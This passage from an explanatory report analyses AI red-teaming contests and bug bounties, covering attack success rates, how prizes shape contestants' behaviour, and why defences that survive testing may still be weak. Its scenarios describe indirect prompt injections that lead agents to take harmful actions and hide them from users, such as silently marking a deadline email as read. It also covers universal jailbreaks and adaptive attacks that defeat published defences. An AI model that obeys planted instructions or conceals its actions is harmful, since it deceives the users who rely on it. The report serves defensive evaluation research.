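Gray Swan's next large contest dealt only with indirect attacks and required attackers to make the agent hide what it had done. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, argue that users tend to read only an agent's final answer and will probably accept the result if the answer mentions nothing odd, even if a record of the agent's actions is available. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who wrote a marketing email in the same inbox, wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

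The contest's 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. Of these scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as email or shopping systems, 15 involved agents that wrote software, and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through its screen. The published success rates cover 37 scenarios, because the organisers left out the four from a pilot round.

Each participant controlled one fixed piece of what the agent read. Participants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could use several tools. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging.

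Two judges then assessed a submission in most scenarios:

1. The *tool judge*, an ordinary program, checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for instance by comparing its tool calls with the one the scenario specified.
2. The *prompt judge*, a language model, read the agent's final turn without seeing the attacker's text. It scored the turn from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, such as whether the agent had avoided any sign that it had noticed the injected instructions. The attack had to pass the threshold of 7 on all of them.

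Thirty-two scenarios required approval from both judges. Two used only the prompt judge, and seven used only the tool judge, so apparently nobody checked whether the agent had concealed anything in those seven. The organisers took the threshold from earlier contests and did not tune it on this one.

Attackers succeeded against all 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

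Because attacks also had to be concealed to count, the success rates understate how often the agents took harmful actions. The tool judge passed about 16% of attacks on Gemini, and about 53% of those also satisfied the prompt judge, which gives the 8.5% success rate. For Opus the second share was about 24%, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% figures are more relevant to an operator who cares about stolen files whether or not the agent mentions them afterwards.

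The organisers gave the models false names to stop participants from choosing targets by reputation. Each participant saw a different random set of names in alphabetical order, with the first one selected by default, so even people who never changed the setting were spread across the models. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. Participants could still switch to whichever model seemed to be failing. Gemini received 19,600 attempts and Opus received 12,000.

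Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts for each model and got nearly straight lines. The lines should have flattened as the contest went on if attackers had been using up a small number of weaknesses, so attackers could apparently have kept succeeding at about the same rate.

A success did not necessarily expose a new weakness, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and an attacker could score again with essentially the same attack by changing a few words. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The contest also added new scenarios in its second main round, which would have steepened a flattening curve. For some models the curve steepened for a while, probably when somebody found an attack that worked widely and reused it.

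Removing duplicates also meant that participants got no credit for a repeated-mistake attack. Such an attack is less reliable against a language model than against an image classifier, because a language model can give different replies to the same input. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

They also reran the same collection on the other models. The 44 attacks selected from those that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks selected from those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus. Thousands of successes against weak models may therefore be poor evidence of whether a stronger one is safe.

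Like the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, this contest tested vendors' models. The closest thing to an entered defence was Meta's SecAlign, the specially trained model on which the LLMail-Inject attacks had also been replayed. The organisers asked vendors whose services included filters against attacks to switch them off, and they disabled the step-by-step reasoning that most of the models could do before answering. Customers might therefore get better protection than these results suggest.

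Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. They reason that real attackers rarely see the whole conversation, as the participants did. But a more skilled group with the same information could have done better, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

### What counts as an attempt?

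The Arena's 8,648 successes can be 3.2% or 12.8%, depending on the denominator. Participants held 271,588 chats, in each of which they tried one attack on one model. They submitted 67,634 of the results for judging. Then

$$\frac{8{,}648}{271{,}588}\approx 3.2\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{8{,}648}{67{,}634}\approx 12.8\%.$$

The first figure estimates how often an attempt succeeded, and Dziemian and colleagues use it for each model. The second depends heavily on how selective participants were about what they submitted. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on each of two models and break each one 30 times. If they submit 300 results for the first model and 100 for the second, the success rates per submission are 10% and 30%, although the models resisted attacks equally well. If participants submitted only results they were sure had succeeded, the rate would move towards 100% even though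 the models were no weaker.

A smaller flaw in the 3.2% figure is that it counts all unsubmitted chats as failures. Nobody judged these chats, and some may have been successes that the participants overlooked.

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge has a headline success rate of 12.7%, which Zou and colleagues calculated by dividing successes by user sessions. Dividing by attempts gives about 3.4%. The Arena's 12.8% is a different measure, so it can't be compared directly with the 12.7%.

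| Contest | Whose defence | Attempts | Successes | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML 2024 | Participants' | 137,063 chats | 5,461 | 4.0% |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | Organisers' | 370,724 emails | about 3,000 | 0.8% |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | None added to vendors' models | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | None added to vendors' models, filters off | 271,588 chats | 8,648 | 3.2% |

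The rates in the last column do not rank the defences, even when they have the same kind of denominator. A chat in the SaTML contest could contain many messages, while an attempt in LLMail-Inject was one email whose effect the sender could not see. The Arena, unlike the SaTML contest, required concealment. The rates also depend on how participants spent their time, because practising on a hard target lowers the attack success rate and reusing a working attack raises it.

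### Entered defences again: Security Arena, 2026

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports on Security Arena, a contest in March and April 2026 that again let participants enter defences, two years after the SaTML contest. Its attackers were programs, as in the 2017 image contest. Each team wrote software that directed a language model to attack or defend. All the teams used the same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, so differences in the results came from the teams' software, whose effect a contest between vendors' models can't isolate.

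Teams entered 21 attackers and 20 defenders, and the organisers added one of each. Teams developed their programs on ten practice scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 21 others. In a typical scenario, the defender had a job, such as assessing suppliers or reviewing program code, and the attacker controlled part of the material the defender worked on. A battle lasted up to ten rounds. Ordinary code decided whether the attacker had won, for example by checking whether a given supplier had received a security score of at least 70.

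Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 scored battles, or 19.6%. Their success rate was 26.5 percentage points higher against the worst defence than against the best. These rates are per battle, so they should be higher than rates per attempt.

The organisers had excluded another 838 battles in which the defender's software or connection failed, possibly for reasons unrelated to the attack. If they had counted all of these as wins for the attackers, the overall rate would have been 23.2%.

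Security Arena also checked whether defenders still answered harmless requests helpfully. A language-model judge assessed the responses to 9,171 such requests, and the median team passed 96.6% on the first attempt. These requests came from the practice scenarios, though, so a defence might have refused more often in the 21 scenarios that counted.

In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues had three commercial models attack and defend under identical conditions for up to 15 rounds. Attackers succeeded in the first round in at most 1.0% of battles against any defender. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extra rounds helped mainly because the attacker could learn from them. In a smaller test limited to 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36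 battles, while those who could not won none.

The results of this experiment also depended heavily on the code that decided who had won. The main check recorded 108 successes in 945 battles. A broader check, which also searched the model's refusals and quotations for forbidden text, recorded 152. In one scenario, where a compliance assistant had to keep details of a supplier's assessment confidential, the main check found no successes in 15 battles against Opus and the broader one found 11. Some of the additional cases were real disclosures that the main check had missed. In others, the model had only repeated a forbidden phrase that the attacker had supplied, which broke the rule as written but gave the attacker no new information.

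## How do the prizes and entry rules shape what people do?

Contestants work on whatever earns points or money, so the prize rules influence which weaknesses they look for and when they report them. The bird-or-bicycle plan set aside as much money for defenders as for attackers, but the later schemes described below pay only attackers.

### Half the money for one defence

Brown and colleagues never fixed the size of the prize pool, but they planned to give half of it to the first defence that survived 90 days with a *stake* on it. A stake is a small sum promised to whoever breaks that defence. The other half would go to attackers.

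A newly published defence would have no stake, so anyone who broke it would earn only honour. It could then get a stake in two ways:

- *The review board pays.* Every few weeks a board of researchers who had helped to organise the contest would pick the best entries. They wanted defences that were easy to reproduce and run and that nobody had broken. They would favour peer-reviewed work, and might accept a well-known defence from a top conference even if it was hard to run. They did not expect to have enough money to stake every entry.
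- *The team pays.* Any team could put up the stake for its own defence. If an attacker broke the defence, he would get the money. If nobody ever did, the team would get it back along with its share of the defender prize.

Attackers could submit pictures at any time, and the judges would review them after each Friday's publication. Teams that broke the same defence in the same week would split its stake, and defenders whose defences were staked in the same batch and survived would split the defender prize. The organisers might also add smaller prizes for surviving less than 90 days. People connected with the contest could enter but not win money, and the board could withhold a prize for cheating.

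To qualify, a team needed an email address linked to a published preprint, or the board's permission. Each team could submit at most ten attacks a day, because people had to judge every picture. With 100 active teams and three judges per picture, that limit allows 3,000 judgements a day. It would hardly have slowed the search for mistakes, since attackers had the model's weights and could test millions of pictures on their own computers. It mainly restricted how often they could test what the judges would accept.

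### When does it pay to stake your own defence?

The following sums are only an illustration, because the organisers never announced any amounts. Suppose the defender prize is $D=\$50{,}000$ and the stake is $s=\$2{,}000$. A team that stakes its own defence wins $D$ if the defence survives, which has probability $p$, and otherwise loses $s$. Staking pays on average when

$$pD-(1-p)s>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{s}{D+s}=\frac{2{,}000}{52{,}000}\approx3.8\%.$$

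A team that thinks its defence has a one-in-twenty chance of surviving should therefore pay. The threshold is higher if a rival's defence is already well into its 90 days. If there is a 50% chance that the prize will still be available to a defence that survives, the team needs a survival chance of about 7.4%.

So the stake deters only teams that consider their own entries nearly hopeless. Deterring everyone with less than a 20% chance would require a stake of $12,500, which many students with a good idea could not afford. The calculation also depends on the team's own estimate of $p$, and researchers have often been too optimistic about their defences. Those whose published defences Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 would presumably have put their chances well above 4%.

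But self-staking also makes the organisers' money last longer. If they match the $50,000 defender prize with $50,000 for attackers, they can pay for 25 broken defences at $2,000 each. When a team stakes its own weak defence, the team pays the attacker instead.

### When does it pay to hold back an attack?

An attacker who publicly breaks a defence before the board has staked prize money on it earns nothing, and the board will probably not stake money on that defence afterwards. The attacker does better to keep the break secret and hope that the board picks the defence.

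An attacker has more to gain by waiting if his method works on almost any defence. Suppose he finds a way of lighting bicycles that makes models mistake them for birds. New defences have to resist only the pictures that attackers have already submitted. While he submits nothing, teams will keep entering defences with this weakness and the board will keep staking them. Once he uses the method, his pictures become public on Friday and other teams can train against them.

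To continue the illustration, suppose the board stakes one new defence every two weeks, and the method becomes worthless once anyone has used it. Let $h$ be the chance each week that a rival finds the method and uses it first. If the attacker waits $2n$ weeks and then breaks all $n+1$ staked defences at once, he can expect

$$\$2{,}000\,(n+1)(1-h)^{2n}.$$

| Time he waits | Defences he can break | Expected reward, $h=5\%$ | Expected reward, $h=15\%$ | Expected reward, $h=30\%$ |
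|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 weeks | 3 | $4,887 | $3,132 | $1,441 |
| 12 weeks | 7 | $7,565 | $1,991 | $194 |

An attacker is better off waiting two weeks for a second defence unless $h$ is above about 29%. The attacker would still act before day 90, so the delay would not let a weak defence win. But for up to three months, every defender would be unaware of the most important flaw.

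The calculation assumes that other teams can work out the method from the pictures. If they can't, he gains nothing by waiting, because he can use the method on each defence as soon as the board stakes it.

The difference between the two prizes creates a worse problem near day 90. An attacker who can break the leading defence would earn $2,000 for doing so, while its developers would lose the $50,000 prize. Both sides would gain if the developers paid the attacker, say, $10,000 to keep quiet. The board could refuse to pay out if it discovered such a deal, but it probably wouldn't find out.

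Other defenders would have had the opposite incentive. Only the first defence (or batch of defences) to survive wins, so a team with its own defence could gain much more than $2,000 by breaking the leading one. The team would want to use a general method of attack against its rivals as soon as its own defence could resist that method.

Splitting the stake among all the teams that succeed in the same week removes any reason to hurry within that week. It also rewards anyone who can enter twice. If one honest rival breaks the same defence, entering a second team raises a person's share of the stake from half to two-thirds. The preprint requirement makes extra teams harder to set up, though not by much for a research group with several published members.

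### Short prompts, early solvers and rare solutions

Because the main phase never opened, nobody knows whether attackers would have behaved like this. Later contests used different rules, some of which reduced the incentive to wait.

LLMail-Inject, the contest to hijack an email assistant, had a $10,000 prize pool. According to Microsoft, teams got bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few other teams solved. The early bonus encourages teams to work quickly, and the winner was often among the first to solve a level. The rarity bonus encourages them to attack the hardest defences, but it also discourages them from sharing methods during the contest, since every team that copies a method reduces the bonus.

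The follow-up contest, which blocked the emails that had worked before, offered $6,000 to the top three teams. Entrants who knew this in advance might have saved their best attacks for it, but Microsoft didn't announce it until it named the winners of the first contest. The bird-or-bicycle organisers would have published attacks every week under rules that everyone knew from the start, so attackers could have planned around them.

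The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* offered $20,000 in prizes for attacks on agents across 40 challenges. Whoever had the shortest successful prompt on a challenge held its $200 prize until someone found a shorter one. The organisers also paid the seven highest scorers between $250 and $8,000 each. Those seven prizes total $14,600, which leaves too little of the $20,000 to pay $200 on all 40 challenges. Each success scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt.

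The organisers wanted people to keep improving an attack after it had worked. The points alone would have given them little reason to do so. Cutting a prompt from 300 tokens to 100 raises its score from 4,700 to 4,900, while solving another challenge adds several thousand points. The $200 prize rewards brevity much more strongly, because a prompt that is one token too long wins nothing. It also gives a competitor with a very short prompt a reason to submit it just before the deadline, when rivals have no time to beat it.

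Rewarding short prompts gives researchers many variants of each attack. But real attackers can usually make an email as long as they like, and if long, elaborate stories work better on some models, a contest that penalises length will collect too few of them.

The 2026 agent contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, had a $40,000 prize pool and lasted three weeks. Reworded copies of an attack counted as new successes, so participants had a reason to reuse templates that worked. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios each, and four of the five each came from a single person.

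### Developers' bounties for a universal jailbreak

AI companies also run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Several pay for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that gets a model to answer many questions its developer wants it to refuse. An expert may need hours to adapt an ordinary jailbreak from one question to the next, but once an expert has developed a universal one, other people can use it without much skill.

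OpenAI changed its terms considerably in less than a year. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions on biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering the company's moderation. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would win $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but required answers to only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

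Halving the number of questions can make the task much easier. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it works on all ten 10.7% of the time and on all five 32.8% of the time. The questions are probably similar enough that the real difference is smaller. In all these programmes, OpenAI may also give smaller awards for partial success. A researcher whose prompt works on four questions out of five has to choose between reporting it for an unknown sum and continuing to work on it, at the risk that somebody else claims the full reward first.

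Anthropic first ran an invitation-only programme for its released models. It then offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safety system. Testing a system before release lets the company fix flaws before customers depend on it. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later round, which tested an updated version of Anthropic's classifiers. A summary by Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, gives the top reward for that round as $25,000.

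The public challenge of February 2025 was more generous to people without a universal method. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams, two of which had passed the eight levels with several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic now also has a standing programme, partly to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks already circulating in public, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

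### Can the price of a break measure security?

If a reward of $50,000 goes unclaimed, it is tempting to conclude that breaking the system costs more than $50,000. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, turned this idea into a proposal for ordinary software. He defined the *cost to break* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw, and suggested measuring it from both sides:

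- *Upper bound.* Offer a reward for a working attack on a product. If somebody sells you one for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000.
- *Lower bound.* Offer a reward for every new flaw in your own product and repair each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would have done so, and the cost to break is therefore at least the reward.

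The developer can avoid overpaying by starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody claims it. As an early example of a reward that reassured customers, Schechter cited the cryptography company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break its keys.

The lower bound is hard to apply to machine-learning models, because it requires the developer to repair every flaw. Programmers can often fix a software flaw by correcting a few lines, but a model that mistakes an oddly lit bicycle for a bird usually has no such fix. Training it on that picture may leave thousands of similar pictures that it still misclassifies. Paying for every flaw could also be ruinous. At $20,000 each, the Arena's 8,648 successful attacks would have cost about $173 million, although many were variants of one another. OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 terms promised the full reward only to the first person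 who succeeded, and its current programme accepts only approved applicants. An unclaimed reward under such rules is weak evidence of what people outside the programme could do.

Even where the developer can repair flaws, the price depends on who is competing for the reward. Ozment (2004) pointed out in *Bug Auctions* that a rising reward works like an auction. In his example, the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour (he writes "a day", but his sums use hours), reaching $436 after 14 days without a report. Someone who has found a flaw gains $24 by waiting another day, but may lose the whole reward if a rival reports the same flaw first. If the daily chance of that is 5%, waiting is worthwhile until the reward reaches about $480, when the expected loss equals the $24 gain. This figure doesn't depend on how long the flaw took to find.

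This matters most when skill is uneven. If the best attacker can break a model with $500 worth of work and the next best would need $10,000, the best attacker can safely let the reward climb to nearly $10,000 before claiming it. Observers will then conclude that the model is about twenty times as hard to break as it is. AI contests seem to have this imbalance, since a small minority of the Arena's participants did most of the work. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns against judging a defence by the average human attacker, because open contests attract many beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly.

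Many people also attack systems for reasons other than money. Ozment mentions reputation and the pleasure of hacking, and warns that a firm which starts paying for flaws will have to buy reports it used to get free. Contest payments bear this out:

| Contest | Prize money | Attempts | Prize money per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | $10,000 | 370,724 emails | 2.7 cents |
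| Anthropic's public challenge | $55,000 | over 300,000 chats | at most 18 cents |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | $40,000 | 271,588 chats | 15 cents |

The prize money in Microsoft's contest worked out at 3 cents an email, too little to explain why skilled people took part. Microsoft named four winning teams out of 224, and some participants said they had enjoyed the puzzle or had learned a lot. Such motives weaken Schechter's upper bound, because someone who gives an attack to a contest for $200 and a place on the leaderboard may refuse to sell it to a criminal at any price. They also weaken the lower bound, because the reward for breaking a dull or little-known product may go unclaimed simply because nobody tried.

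Automated attackers remove some of these difficulties, since a program needs no fame or enjoyment and its owner can add up the computing bill. But they can also make an old estimate of the cost of breaking a model useless. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 attempts. If each attempt takes a dollar's worth of a person's time, a success costs about $1,000 on average. If a program can make the same attempts for a cent each, a success costs about $10. A reward that nobody claimed last year may be far above the cost of breaking the same model today. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people but may still need less time, so the number of attempts before the first break is a poor way to compare the two.

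Prizes can also be compared only if people agree on how severe each jailbreak is. When Anthropic presented a draft severity scale, it noted that developers and governments had not agreed on one. Without one, a $50,000 reward for getting a model to answer five biology questions cannot be compared with a $200 reward for making an agent send the wrong message.

Finally, an attacker may use one break many times. Schechter suggested that a system which costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, but added in a footnote that this assumes the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The repeated-mistake attack lets them do so at almost no extra cost. Sellers can reuse a break too. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) reports that hackers were selling an attack on Windows for $4,000 to anyone who could pay. That was the price of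 one copy, so we can infer little from it about what the attack cost to develop or how much damage all the buyers together could do.

So a cheap break is fairly good evidence that a system is weak, but an unclaimed reward is poor evidence that one is strong.

### What do defenders get?

Of these schemes, only the bird-or-bicycle plan promised money to people who build defences. On the illustrative figures, a team whose defence had a 10% chance of surviving would have an expected return of $5,000 if the board staked the defence, or $3,200 if the team staked it. That is little for what may be months of work, and the team would have a 90% chance of getting nothing. Small prizes for surviving 10 or 30 days would have made the return less uncertain, but the organisers said only that they might offer them.

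LLMail-Inject, the Arena and the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* offered nothing to outside defenders. The bounties don't either, since the developer is the defender and pays for information about its own system. Outsiders with a better idea for protecting a model can't enter that idea, though they can learn by attacking. The team that came second in LLMail-Inject was from Trend Micro, a security company. Its members told Microsoft that their experience building detectors had helped them and that the contest would benefit their future work.

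Contests also give defenders attacks to test against, but some defenders get more than others. Dziemian and colleagues gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, and gave British and American government institutes the full set. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model, all of which had failed against every commercial model with private weights. Other researchers can ask the organisers to run a model against the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks, but the attacks are fixed, and nobody is paid to adapt them to a new defence.

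## What does it show if a defence survives?

The main bird-or-bicycle prize would have gone to a defence that nobody broke for 90 days. People could take that result as support for any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

- *No listed attack worked.* The tester needs a list of attacks and a record of what happened. The perfect scores in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up support a claim of this kind.
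- *No contestant found an attack.* Readers need to know who tried, for how long, with what access, and whether those who succeeded had a reason to say so.
- *No attack exists.* This takes a proof or a search of every valid input. Researchers can sometimes prove it for small pixel changes, because a perturbation limit defines exactly which images count. Nobody has a comparable definition of every picture of a bird.

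### No successes in 10,000 tries

Suppose an attack succeeds with the same probability $p$ on every try, whatever happened on the others. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 10,000 attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.03%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter, written in ordinary code, that checks a model's replies before the user sees them. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, which gives a bound of 0.02%. Small tests give much weaker bounds. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers never succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is consistent with success in up to 2.3% of similar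 scenarios.

The tries also have to be independent. If 50 people each reword one idea 200 times, counting 50 tries is safer than counting 10,000, and the bound rises to 5.8%.

Above all, the bound applies only to attacks that resemble the earlier ones, and an adaptive attacker looks for one that doesn't. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the error can be. It tests Google's Gemini 4 Argon against a group of 16 language-model agents that share notes and study each other's best attempts, in 100 scenarios with a limit of 150 tries each. When the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios, so the bound would be 3%. When the agents ran on Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 scenarios, and in 34 with a limit of 320 tries.

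Customers may be better protected than this suggests. The planted instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, which a model has less reason to refuse, and the researchers had switched off Google's separate filters.

### A low rate and many tries

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. At 0.5% per try, the rate for the most resistant model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the chance is 39% after 100 tries and over 99% after 1,000.

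Real tries are not independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. Three invented sets of targets, all with an average rate of 0.5%, give very different results:

| Success rate per try | Targets broken after 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% on every target | 39% | 99% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 10% on one target in 20, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% |

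If each target's rate stays fixed, unequal difficulty can only reduce the share that an attacker breaks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the formula behind the middle row. When some targets have rates close to zero, the unbroken share falls roughly as a power law in the number of tries, much more slowly than the exponential fall in the first row.

The same gap appears in figures for Anthropic's models from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

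| Model | Success in 1 try | Number of tries | Measured success | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 tries, so survival in one setting is a poor guide to another.

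Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this slower growth to predict results for large numbers of tries. If $S_n$ is the share of targets broken after $n$ tries, then for larger $N$

$$1-S_N\approx(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is small when many targets are very hard. Using 100 tries per target, they predicted the result after 1,000 with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. A rough fit to the Opus 4.5 figures gives $\alpha\approx0.25$ and about 79% after 1,000 tries. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow such a tidy law, so predictions far beyond the tested range are risky.

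Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one try failed can improve the next, as the tests by Security Arena's organisers showed. If the agents attacking Argon had kept succeeding at the same rate after their first 150 tries, they would have broken about 26 scenarios by the 320th try, but they broke 34. With only 100 scenarios, some of that difference could be chance.

An attacker may succeed without a new idea, just by repeating a request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model from Meta, without trying to trick it. When they made each request once, their judges counted none of the answers as harmful. When they made each request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one answer that was harmful according to a language-model judge, which scored how specific and convincing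 the answers were.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless reply in 1,000 as a successful attack, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries at each target will appear to break about 63% of the targets even if every defence holds.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in October 2025, shows how badly a fixed test can mislead. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. For each defence they chose the methods they thought most likely to work:

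- *Search.* A language model rewrote earlier attempts, using feedback on how close each had come, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- *Reinforcement learning.* An attacking model made five tries in each of 32 sessions per test case, and the researchers updated its weights according to the results.
- *Gradients.* A white-box attack computed which words to change. They used it on only one defence.
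- *People.* More than 500 contestants wrote attacks by hand.

Eight of the defences were tested in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks for agents. The protected model was Gemini 2.5 Pro for every defence except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
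| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 20 |
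| MetaSecAlign | Model trained to resist attacks | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

The other four defences did no better. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both rely on training. Data Sentinel, which checks whether outside text can distract a model from a secret test, was reported to miss almost no attacks. The attackers got past it in every case and made the protected model do their task instead, with over 80% accuracy.

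The contestants also beat every defence they faced. They made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. In the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both people and the search attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because it compares up to 500 of them with a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

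Some of the defences gave partial protection. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the protected model, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. The researchers thought that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini's defences too, but they did not test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

### Why the fixed tests were too kind

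The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who used only that test would have recorded a perfect score for any defence, including one that did nothing. Developers have often seen the attacks on a public list, and some train their defences on them. Researchers also wrote many of those attacks for older models.

A fixed attack cannot adapt to the defence, but an attacker that learns can. Against Data Sentinel, the learning attacker failed almost every time at first, then found a few inputs that partly worked midway through training and improved quickly. A tester who had stopped early would have concluded that the defence was sound because the attacker had not yet improved.

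The same thing happened repeatedly with earlier defences, including image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 and Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that breaking another took two and a half hours from when the attackers first looked at the code. For language models, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises work by Zhan and colleagues, who in 2025 got past each of the eight defences they tested more than half the time.

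An adaptive test may still be too weak if the defence's developers run it themselves. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) presents an attack designed to evade a defence whose developers had reported 0% attack success in their own adaptive test. A stronger attack does not always make such a large difference. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), average attack success against several defences for a small model rose from 21.7% with the strongest fixed attacks to 41.8% with the strongest adaptive ones.

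We can't infer from this record what share of all defences could be broken. Researchers tend to pick defences they expect to break, and they have little reason to publish failed attempts. Nasr's team also left out agents that fix their plan before reading any outside text. Most of the attacks would certainly have failed against these agents, but they can do only a limited range of tasks.

A related approach puts ordinary code between the agent and its tools to block actions that break a written policy. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, Progent, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically against Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used only one handwritten attack template and a weak model, and they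 say the result does not establish that the defence is robust.

### Are the newer problems harder?

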